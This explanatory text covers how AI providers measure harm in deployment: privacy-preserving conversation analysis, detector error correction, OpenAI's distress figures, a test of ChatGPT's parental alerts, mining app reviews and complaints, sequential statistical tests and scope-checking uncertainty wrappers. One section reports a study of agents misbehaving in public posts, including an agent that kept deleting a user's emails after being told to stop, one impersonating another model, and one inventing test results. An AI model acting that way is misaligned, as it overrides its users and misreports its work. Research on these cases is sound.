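Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) offers one answer to the privacy problem: analysts see only summaries and counts for groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves. A model extracts a short description from each conversation, leaving out personal details, and a program clusters the descriptions. Clio then drops clusters with too few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example), and another model checks each remaining cluster's summary for personal information.

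In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that opened the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the company could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and material that might help people break its usage policies. The conversations came from consumer accounts, so the results don't cover business use or applications that other companies have built on Claude.

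The safeguards can still fail. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that personal details might slip through several stages if the stages share a weakness, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from this kind of summary. Readers can also sometimes work out a suppressed number from the others. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the missing one must be high. For the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

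That would protect users better but hide more of the rare harms. In the medicines example, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 harmful answers. Even if the program put all 25 in one cluster, a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove that cluster or merge it into another. The summaries also lose details a pharmacist needs. "User asks for the maximum dose of a cold remedy" looks harmless unless the reader knows about the other tablets, and nothing connects the two if the man with flu asked about those tablets in a separate conversation.

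A provider can recover some of this detail by letting a few trained reviewers read flagged conversations, though this intrudes on the privacy of the people in them. For simpler signals, it may not need the text. Henley's team couldn't send users' raw data back to its servers, so it looked for indicators that the software could detect on the user's device, such as whether somebody undid a suggestion.

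### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

Suppose the provider now runs a detector for harmful answers on all million conversations. The detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag.

The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms, so if *p* is the true share of harmful answers:

flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

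Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

flagged share = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p*:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, it would produce a tenth as many false alarms as the detector in the earlier example. It would flag 90 of the 100 harmful answers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags would be right. From the flagged share of 0.109%, the formula would correctly give a harmful share of 0.01%, or 100 answers.

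But the provider has to know the specificity almost exactly. If it is really 99.89%, the same 1,090 flags give an estimate just below zero, because false alarms alone would account for all of them. If it is 99.91%, the estimate is about 211. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 100 to about 113.

Measuring specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point would require people to check about 380,000 randomly chosen conversations. The pharmacist would do better to read the 1,090 flagged conversations and find the 90 harmful answers among them. This would show that there were at least 90 harmful answers, whatever the specificity is. It would still be hard to find out how many the detector missed, because the other 10 are scattered among nearly 999,000 unflagged conversations.

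The correction also assumes that the detector is as accurate on this month's conversations as it was in testing. A test on clear-cut examples can make both numbers look better than they are in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known published figures of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which appeared in October 2025.

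| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*The message figure is broader, and includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

These are small percentages of a very large number of users. Even with the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring, 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week. Some people appear in more than one row.

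OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. It also explained that finding a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. But it didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors, or say whether it had corrected the figures for their errors. Those errors matter because the share can be as small as 0.01% of messages. A detector with a specificity of 99.99% would flag that many messages even if no user had psychosis or mania.

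Counting flagged users rather than flagged messages can raise the false alarm rate. Suppose a provider counts a user as soon as any of their messages is flagged, and the detector wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000. Among people who send 100 messages a week, about 0.1% would be counted by mistake, which is more than the published figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may well count differently. Detectors can also miss content they should flag. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI attributed failures to block some content mostly to a classifier that underestimated its severity.

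The percentages describe the people using ChatGPT and don't measure how safely it answers them. The application may have failed if it replies badly to someone considering suicide, but not simply because that person wrote to it. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across these areas, but it didn't give the share of real conversations that still got such a reply. It is also difficult to decide which replies fall short, since clinicians who judged whether particular replies were acceptable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

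### The test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI can also alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when its systems flag a conversation about suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder. Employees review the flagged content first, and the company aims to notify the parent within an hour, its head of youth and families said in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

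Researchers at a US non-profit tested these alerts for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment published in October 2026. They created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account, and wrote as one of four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the researchers stated the danger explicitly in every one. The parent accounts received no alerts.

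Wider testing over several weeks produced four alerts. Before the teen mode launched in August, the researchers sent 990 prompts from one linked account. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, the researchers used another account to send 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource, and two alerts arrived within the hour.

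Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI offered a different explanation, that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. It has since added this to its help page. The researchers found that some of their new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and they stood by their interpretation. OpenAI repeated its objection in a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), arguing that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active.

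Under either explanation, new accounts would get no alerts and old ones would get some, because an account with weeks of history has usually been linked for weeks too. Results from the accounts linked for more than three hours could show which is right, but Common Sense Media's note on the dispute doesn't include how many there were or whether the three hours had passed before the conversations began. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day and then hold the same conversations.

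The waiting period doesn't easily explain an alert that came three days late, although OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical problem may have delayed messages. Two alerts for 541 prompts don't mean that the detector missed the other 539, because OpenAI may intend one alert to cover a whole episode, and the psychiatrists decided which prompts called for a crisis resource, not which ones a parent should hear about.

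Someone outside OpenAI can't tell whether a message was missed, a reviewer decided not to notify, an email was delayed or the link was inactive. OpenAI's records should show which happened. The cause would have made no difference to a parent who linked the accounts that evening because they were worried.

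## Turning complaints and harm reports into evidence of a pattern

Complaints and other reports are more useful than behavioural signals in one way: the user says what went wrong. A single report that the assistant gave a wrong dose is reason enough for a pharmacist to read the conversation. But you can't tell from one report whether the assistant gives wrong doses more often to voice users, or more often since the last update. That takes many reports, and some idea of why some people sent them and others didn't.

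### Where reports come from

| Source | What a report usually contains | What distorts the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Report button in the application | A comment, plus the conversation and version if the provider attaches them | Users have to find the button and think it worth pressing |
| Support ticket | A problem the user wants solved | Lost passwords and refunds can bury safety problems |
| App-store review | A star rating and a few sentences | Readers can't check the conversation, and campaigns can flood the page |
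| Public post | A screenshot or a link to the conversation | Funny and shocking cases spread, and some are fake |
| Public database | A completed form or a summary of a news story | Entries can be late, and news coverage affects what gets in |

All of these sources suffer from under-reporting. Dai and colleagues suggest that people may not know they can report a problem, or may find it too much trouble. People may also fail to notice the problem. In the survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users of generative AI recalled a good experience with it, but most recalled no bad one. This could mean that failures are rare or that people rarely recognise them.

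A report button inside an application doesn't help people who are harmed by the application but don't use it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people other than the system's users.

Publicity also distorts the evidence from complaints. The sycophantic GPT-4o update affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have fed "spiritual delusions". When Dai and colleagues wrote about these cases in June 2025, OpenAI had published nothing that addressed them directly. They suspect this was partly because Reddit spreads individual stories and is worse than X at showing how many people share a problem, though delusions are also harder to fix than a bad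 update. Publicity can raise the reporting rate too, because users who would have kept quiet may write in after a news story about, for example, wrong doses. Complaints can then rise even if the assistant hasn't changed.

Counts of reports can be too high when many people describe the same event, but incident databases can also undercount. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that AI incident databases rely heavily on news stories, and that an incident can take months to appear. Their own study covers nearly 700 incidents, but the OECD's incident monitor lists it as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

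Some reports come from organised campaigns. In "review bombing", a crowd floods a product's page with bad reviews, often over a grievance that has little to do with how well the product works. A provider can check whether an in-app report matches a real conversation, but it usually can't do this for an app store review.

### What researchers have found in app-store reviews

App-store reviews come from a wider range of people than most research covers. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) notes that these people include non-experts who would be unlikely to join a formal study. Researchers collect these reviews in very large numbers and use programs to find the relevant ones.

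AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, had a language model sort 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps by topic. The model was right 91% of the time on reviews that people had checked. Over the years, reviews about emotional connection shifted from enjoyment of the novelty to worry about dependency and addiction. That shift would be a useful warning to a provider that had tested only for accuracy. But it doesn't show that individual users became dependent, since different people may have written the earlier and later reviews.

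Finding complaints about a specific kind of harm requires a narrower search. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) looked for complaints of harassment by Replika, a companion chatbot. They used one program to pick out the 35,105 negative reviews from 154,315 in English. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheap, now old model, then flagged 1,040 of those. Two people read all the flagged reviews and confirmed 800, so 23% of the flags were wrong.

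The 800 reviews describe similar experiences, such as unwanted sexual pictures and a chatbot that carried on after the user objected. They are strong evidence of a real problem, because hundreds of reviewers are unlikely to have invented the same complaint. But 800 is a poor estimate of how many reviewers had the experience. To save money, the researchers dropped every review longer than 68 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and those may have included the most detailed accounts. The model agreed well with human judgements in a test on 500 reviews, but nobody read the roughly 34,000 negative reviews it did not flag.

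Percentages from such studies need even more care. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) searched app reviews for complaints about hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical output that a model presents as if it were sound. It began with about 3 million reviews of 90 apps. Keyword searches cut these to 20,000, a scoring program ranked them, and two researchers read 1,000 from the top of the list and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination.

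The study reports a prevalence of about 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000 reviews. But that treats the 19,000 unread reviews as if none contained a hallucination report. Dividing by the 1,000 reviews that people read gives 35%, and dividing by all 3 million gives about 0.01%. The 35% would apply to the whole 20,000 only if the 1,000 were a random sample. Massenon and colleagues mention random sampling, but they also say they took the top-ranked reviews. None of these percentages is the share of answers that contain a hallucination, because no one knows how many answers the reviewers received.

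### Misbehaving agents in posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched public posts for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They selected posts on X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

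| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts found, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| After a cheap model removed the clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| After Claude Opus 4.6 kept those scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| After merging reports of the same incident | 698 |

In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent that had failed to start a different company's model pretended to be that model for seven hours. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, but some users permanently lost data.

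A program first grouped posts with similar wording, then joined groups that described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. The researchers also checked 14 viral incidents by hand. In all, merging removed 22% of the 895 reports.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. So people talking more about AI misbehaviour doesn't fully explain the rise.

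The increase could still be due to people using more agents. The study has no measure of exposure, such as the number of agent sessions each month. If that number also grew 4.9 times, the rate of incidents per session stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that people may also have become better at posting good evidence.

It is also uncertain how many of the 698 are genuine. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the two human reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But a test on 52 posts can't rule out the small error rate that would matter here. If the model wrongly passed just 1 in 400 of the irrelevant posts it scored, about half of the 895 would be mistakes. (Mistakes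 of that kind should grow roughly in line with the number of posts, so they wouldn't easily explain the 4.9-fold rise.)

Some cases also rely on what the AI said when its user confronted it. One agent said it had invented test results to sound authoritative. It may well have invented the results, but its statement is weak evidence of why, because a model pressed to explain itself will usually produce an explanation, whether or not it is accurate. The study best supports the claim that agents sometimes do these things outside the laboratory. A developer could use the individual cases to write new tests without knowing how common such cases are.

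### Aggregated individual reporting

Researchers who mine reviews and posts can use only what people happened to write. Dai and colleagues propose instead collecting reports in order to learn how a particular system behaves, an approach they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by the system report specific experiences with it. Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time and decides which findings will lead to action.

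Two American databases show why it matters to analyse reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but the bureau doesn't analyse the complaints as a whole, and academics were the ones who found troubling trends in them. By contrast, the health agencies that run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) watch for vaccines with an abnormally high frequency of reports, and a single report matters mainly as part of that count.

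The provider, a customer or an outside body could run such a scheme for an AI application. The provider has the logs and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore an embarrassing result. A customer such as a hospital might collect reports on software that writes up doctors' appointments. If the reports showed repeated errors in notes about pregnancy complications, the hospital could warn its maternity staff while the developer worked on a repair. An outside body is more independent, but it sees only what people send in and can't change the product. Mozilla's study of YouTube recommendations, which used reports from volunteers, found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

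For the medicines assistant, a report could include the conversation, the names of the medicines, the input mode and the software version. The provider might decide in advance that after two confirmed reports of a wrong dose for the same medicine, it will suspend answers about that medicine until a pharmacist has checked the leaflet. The provider could apply this rule without statistics, but would need them to judge whether voice users are worse off than everyone else.

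Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI when they wrote. They concede that too few people may send reports, or that the reports may be too noisy or biased to use, but argue that the only way to find out is to build such a scheme.

### Why checking every week produces false alarms

Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for checking reports often, which the operator of a scheme like this will want to do to find problems early.

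Suppose the provider tests every week whether voice users are over-represented among the complaints, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong and the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. If the provider tests 20 groups of users every week, it should expect an average of one false alarm a week.

If the provider tests the running total each week instead of only the new complaints, the tests overlap and the 93% no longer applies exactly, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with every test. The provider could require much stronger evidence each week, for instance by dividing the 5% threshold by 52. That keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but the provider has to decide in advance how many tests it will run, and start again when the year is over.

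### A test that can run continuously

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, describes a test that the operator can update after every report for as long as it likes. For each group of users, the test raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of use. The operator chooses β. Voice users account for 10% of the medicines assistant's conversations, so with β = 2 the test checks whether they send more than 20% of the complaints.

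The calculation is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets before each report that it will come from a voice user. The odds are fair if exactly 20% of reports do. The gambler also chooses a stake between 0 and 1, here fixed at 0.4, which controls how much each result matters. A report from a voice user multiplies the money by:

1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.32

A report from a text user multiplies it by:

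1 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.92

Suppose a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.32 when a report comes from a voice user and by 0.92 when it doesn't. If voice users send exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If they send less than 20%, the gambler loses money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that voice users send more than 20% of reports.

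By Ville's inequality, a gambler who faces fair or unfavourable odds has at most a 1 in 200 chance of turning £1 into £200, however long the game lasts and however often someone checks the balance. If the provider runs a separate game for each of 20 groups and raises an alarm about any group whose gambler reaches £200, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20 × 1/200, or 10%.

Dai and colleagues work with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. Each group starts with a score of 0, and every report changes the score:

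new score = old score + ln(1 + stake × (*x* − β × share of use))

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(number of groups / α), where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With 20 groups and α = 0.1, the threshold is ln(200), or about 5.3.

Voice users send 500 of the assistant's 950 monthly complaints, or 53%. Each voice complaint adds 0.278 to the score and each text complaint subtracts 0.083. The average gain per complaint is:

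0.53 × 0.278 − 0.47 × 0.083 = 0.108

Dividing 5.3 by 0.108 gives 49. The last complaint usually pushes the score slightly past the threshold, so the alarm comes after about 50 complaints on average. The provider gets that many in less than two days.

Testing more groups delays the alarm only slightly. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 20 groups to 200 means waiting for about 21 more complaints.

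The stake matters more. A stake of 1 would have raised the alarm after about 26 complaints. But if voice users had sent only 25% of complaints, a gambler staking 1 would have lost money on average, while one staking 0.4 would have profited slowly and raised the alarm after roughly 770 complaints. The provider doesn't know the true share in advance, so Dai and colleagues adjust the stake as reports arrive. A fixed stake is also valid, because the only requirement is to set each stake before seeing the report it applies to.

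### From extra reports to extra harm

The alarm shows that voice users are over-represented among the complaints. To conclude anything about harm, the provider has to assume something about how readily voice users complain.

Dai and colleagues divide the number of reports from a group by the number of harmful events in it, and do the same for all users together. Suppose the group's ratio is at most *b* times the overall ratio. The quantities are related as follows:

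share of reports / share of use = relative risk × (group's reports per harmful event / overall reports per harmful event)

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. After an alarm, the left-hand side is more than β. The bracket on the right is at most *b*, so the relative risk must be at least β/*b*. With β = 2 and *b* = 1.25, the rate of harm among voice users is at least 1.6 times the average.

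The provider can rerun the test on the same complaints with a higher β to get a stronger result. At β = 4, with the same stake, the alarm goes off after around 170 complaints and the bound rises to 3.2.

### The test on vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues ran the test on past reports to VAERS to see how it would have performed. Some people, especially young men, developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, but only later analyses confirmed which group was most affected.

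The researchers took all the reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and α = 0.1, the betting-style test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Even with β = 3, it needed only 80 reports. The order of the reports made some difference. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in around 80 of the shuffles.

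This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They point out that an operator might have learned this from the case studies in early 2021. A system that had to watch for 1,000 different side effects in all 29 groups would need a threshold of 12.6 instead of 5.7, and more reports to reach it. A health agency would still have had to find out whether the vaccine was the cause.

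### What can go wrong with the assumptions

The test assumes that whoever runs it knows each group's share of use. A provider can get this from its logs, but an outsider often can't. For the vaccine test, Dai and colleagues had separate figures for age and sex but none for the combinations, so they multiplied the two to estimate the combined shares. Shares also change. Suppose a redesign doubles voice use from 10% to 20% of conversations and the provider forgets to update the test. If voice users complain as often as everyone else, they will send 20% of complaints. That is twice their old share, which puts them at the threshold for β = 2, so a complaint rate even slightly above average could eventually set off the alarm.

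The basic version also assumes that reports are independent. Twenty voice complaints in a row would take the score from 0 to the threshold, because 1.32 to the 20th power is more than 200. A single outage that prompted 20 voice users to complain could therefore set off the alarm, and so could 20 friends who share a grudge. Merging duplicate reports first helps, but merging too many could hide a real pattern by treating separate injuries as one event.

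The limit on differences in reporting is the hardest assumption to defend. Dai and colleagues tested it on about 183,000 rejected applications for home loans at three large American lenders. They counted a rejection as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Since they knew who had been rejected, they could simulate different patterns of complaining and compare the alarms with the truth.

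| Who complained | Highest ratio of reports to harm in any group, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 1.4 times |
| Everyone who was rejected | 2.3 times |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 2.7 times |

Given these figures, a *b* of 1.25 looks optimistic. If *b* is 2.3, an alarm at β = 2 guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.87, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test still did better than its guarantee, as the first group that the betting-style version flagged had an average true relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on β and the pattern of complaints. But lenders had in fact wronged some groups more often than others, and an operator can't assume that in advance.

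The assumption could be badly wrong for the medicines assistant. Suppose harmful answers are equally common in voice and text, so that 10 of the 100 each month occur in voice conversations. Voice users then send 500 complaints for 10 harmful answers, or 50 per harmful answer, while users overall send 950 for 100, or 9.5 per harmful answer. The true *b* is therefore about 5.3. The alarm would have correctly detected that voice users complain more, but the claim that they suffer at least 1.6 times the average rate of harm would be false.

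One remedy is to run the test only on complaints that a pharmacist has confirmed as harmful, but the assistant gets just two of those a month. Even if 53% of them came from voice users, collecting 50 would take about two years. Counting complaints that mention a dose, a side effect or a symptom might be a workable compromise. These would be more common than confirmed cases and would exclude complaints about slow replies, though perhaps not those about misheard medicine names.

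### Faults that affect everyone equally

The sequential test compares groups with one another, so it can't detect a fault that affects them all equally. If an update doubled the number of harmful answers for both voice and text users, each group's share of the reports would stay the same.

To catch such a fault, the provider has to compare the total number of reports with the number expected for that amount of use. Vaccine monitoring commonly uses the historical rate of a symptom as a similar baseline. Dai and colleagues say an operator could put such baselines into their tests, but would need a new analysis of reporting behaviour to draw conclusions about harm.

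Rare failures make this comparison difficult too. If harmful answers doubled, the medicines assistant should get four complaints a month about them instead of two. But even if the average stayed at two, about one month in seven would have four or more by chance, assuming complaints arrive independently. The increase would be invisible in the total for all complaints. A burst of publicity can also raise that total without any change in the answers.

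### Using duplicates to estimate the reporting rate

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the provider knew its reporting rate. Dai and colleagues treat estimating that rate as a separate research problem and cite work on reports that residents send to their cities. Duplicate reports complicate a count, but they can help estimate the reporting rate.

Suppose a mistake in one leaflet causes the assistant to give the same wrong dose in 500 conversations, and 10 users complain about it. Because the logs show how many conversations the mistake affected, the provider can calculate a reporting rate of 10/500, or 2%. This estimate is most reliable if an engineer found the mistake without the help of complaints, since faults found through complaints tend to be the ones people complain about. If a complaint revealed the mistake, the provider can count only the affected conversations and complaints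 that came after that complaint.

Even when the provider can't tell how many people encountered each fault, it can estimate how many faults nobody reported. If reports arrive independently, with an average of *m* per fault, the numbers of faults with no reports, one report and two reports are in the proportions 1 : *m* : *m*²/2 (a Poisson distribution). The number of faults reported twice divided by the number reported once is therefore *m*/2.

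If the complaints describe 60 faults reported once, 12 reported twice and 2 reported three times, then *m* = 2 × 12/60 = 0.4, and the number of faults with no reports is 60/0.4 = 150. The provider has received reports of 74 of an estimated 224 faults, or about a third.

The 150 is better treated as a minimum. Obvious faults attract several reports, while hardly anyone notices the subtlest ones. One user's public post can also prompt others to report the same fault. Both effects increase the number of duplicates, which makes the reporting look more complete than it is.

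Neither method works directly for a harmful answer that occurs in only one private conversation. No other user saw what the assistant told the man with flu, so nobody else could have reported it. The provider has to assume that people report such answers about as often as they report shared faults, but a mistake in a leaflet is probably easier to spot than two correct answers that are dangerous together. An estimate from shared faults is still better than a guess, if the support team records how many reports it merged into each case.

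## Checking whether the application is used under tested conditions

Users complain after something has gone wrong, and most failures never lead to a complaint. The provider's logs contain at least some conditions of use for every conversation, so the provider can continuously compare live use with the conditions it tested. Use outside those conditions isn't necessarily harmful. An assistant that the provider tested only in English may give excellent answers in Portuguese, but the test results are no evidence that it does.

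### Writing down a scope that software can check

Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles call the tested scope the *operational design domain*, while researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, call it the *target application scope*.

"Ordinary city driving" is too vague for a program to check. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) used a more precise scope for a pedestrian detector: a vehicle in an urban area in Germany, in many kinds of weather, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. A car could check the country by GPS and the type of area from a map. The distance is harder to check, because a car that relies on its camera has to detect a pedestrian before it can measure how far away they are.

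The scope of the medicines assistant might look like this:

| Condition | Tested scope | Live measurement | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Language-identification program | Very short or mixed messages |
| Age group | Adults | Age given at sign-up | A teenager on a parent's account |
| Input mode | Text, or speech without much background noise | Input mode and noise level | Accents missing from the tests |
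| Software | Two named versions | Version number in the log | Server changes without a new version number |
| Medicine | 400 medicines with an official leaflet | Name matched against a list | Misspelt or misheard names |
| Purpose | How to take a medicine | A detector's judgement of the conversation | Almost everything |

If a condition has a clear boundary, a program can check each conversation and count those that fall outside it. If not, the program can measure how similar the live inputs are to those used in development.

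The man with flu passes every check in the table. He is an English-speaking adult who types two questions about listed medicines. The second answer was dangerous because he was already taking paracetamol, and no row covers what else a user is taking. The provider could restrict the scope to people taking one medicine at a time, but it would then have to ask users what else they take. A scope check only finds use under conditions that the provider has excluded, so it misses dangers that the provider overlooked when it wrote the scope.

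### How the uncertainty wrapper works

Conditions also affect how well an application works inside its scope. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018) sorts errors by whether they come from the model's own limits, poor input, or use outside the scope. For example, a program that reads traffic signs might confuse two similar signs on a clear day, misread a sign through a dirty lens, or misread a foreign sign that it wasn't trained on.

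Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper in 2019 to quantify all of these. The wrapper is a separate program that estimates the chance that an output is wrong. It doesn't use the model's internals, and it can use information that the model never receives, such as a rain sensor reading.

One half of the wrapper collects data such as the car's GPS position and estimates the probability that the car is outside the tested scope.

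The other half estimates how much error to expect from the quality of the input. It measures things like rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, then uses a decision tree, a series of questions that sorts inputs into groups with similar error rates. Developers run the model on fresh examples with known answers and count the errors in each group. Since a small group can have a low error rate by chance, the wrapper reports an upper limit at a chosen level of confidence instead of the observed rate. If the model gets 2 of 200 images in a group wrong, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper limit at 99.9% confidence is about 5.5%.

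The wrapper then combines the two halves. If every out-of-scope output counts as wrong, an output is right only when the car is in scope and the model has read the sign correctly:

chance of error = 1 − (1 − chance of being out of scope) × (1 − error expected from input quality)

A 5% chance of being out of scope and an expected error of 1.7% give a combined uncertainty of about 6.6%. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* includes a diagram with three possible uncertainty estimates for the same reading of a 50 km/h sign: below 0.2%, below 1.7% and below 100%. The last estimate gives no assurance that the reading is correct, which is appropriate when the car has left its tested scope.

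An expert can read the decision tree and object to it, but its boundaries are abrupt. A pedestrian who moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away can fall into a group with a very different error rate. Gerber and colleagues tried five alternatives, which all gave smoother estimates but were harder to interpret and took longer to run. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising.

### What the evaluations have tested

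Most published applications of the wrapper involve cars. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied it to blood samples from 100 healthy donors. A laboratory instrument measured about 65,000 events in each sample, most of them single cells, and small neural networks decided which events belonged to each of four cell types. The wrapper estimated the uncertainty of each decision and added up the estimates to give a range for each cell type's share of the sample.

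The ranges were usually wider when the network's count was further from the true one, so a doctor could use them to decide which samples to check by hand. They contained the true count in most cases but were too narrow in a few, possibly because the calculation treats events as independent even though thousands come from the same person's blood.

This is an early result, and it covers only half of the wrapper. All the samples were within the intended scope, so Jöckel and colleagues didn't build the part that checks scope. They suggest it could use the patient's age and sex, or unusual measurements. Doctors use these cell counts to look for immune disorders, so the patients who most need an accurate count may be the least like the healthy donors.

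A larger test on traffic signs also left out the scope check. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used real photographs of German signs and added artificial rain, fog, dirt and blur. The model misread 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over successive images of the same sign cut this to 5.57%. For about two thirds of the cases, the wrapper could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the chance of error was at most 0.72%. The wrapper can therefore identify when the model is reliable, but only if the car is in Germany, which the test did not check.

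Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a newer method that compares a batch of live images with the training images using a statistical distance, a number that grows as the two sets become less alike. To estimate the model's error from this distance, the developers blurred and fogged some test images, measured how the model's accuracy fell as the distance grew, and fitted a curve to the results.

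In a test on a model for German traffic signs, ten batches of ordinary sign images scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten of photographed house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. The contrast was weaker for a model that detects people. Batches of everyday photographs scored up to 0.15, while street scenes from a different collection scored around 0.44.

The method clearly identifies the street scenes as different, but Fraunhofer IESE doesn't report the detector's accuracy on them, so we don't know whether it works worse there. A curve fitted to blurred and foggy images may not apply to clear pictures of an unfamiliar place.

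The method also needs a batch of inputs, so it can't judge a single one. Someone has to choose the batch size and the distance that should cause concern. SafeML, an earlier related method, had no rule for setting that threshold. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a systematic way to set it and uses power analysis, a standard calculation of how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, to choose the number of samples.

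### Turning scope into a bound on unsafe outputs

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how to combine test results with an estimate of out-of-scope use. (An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.)

Let p_out be the probability that a given use is out of scope. An unsafe output has to occur either in scope or out of scope, so:

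p(unsafe) = p(unsafe if in scope) × (1 − p_out) + p(unsafe if out of scope) × p_out

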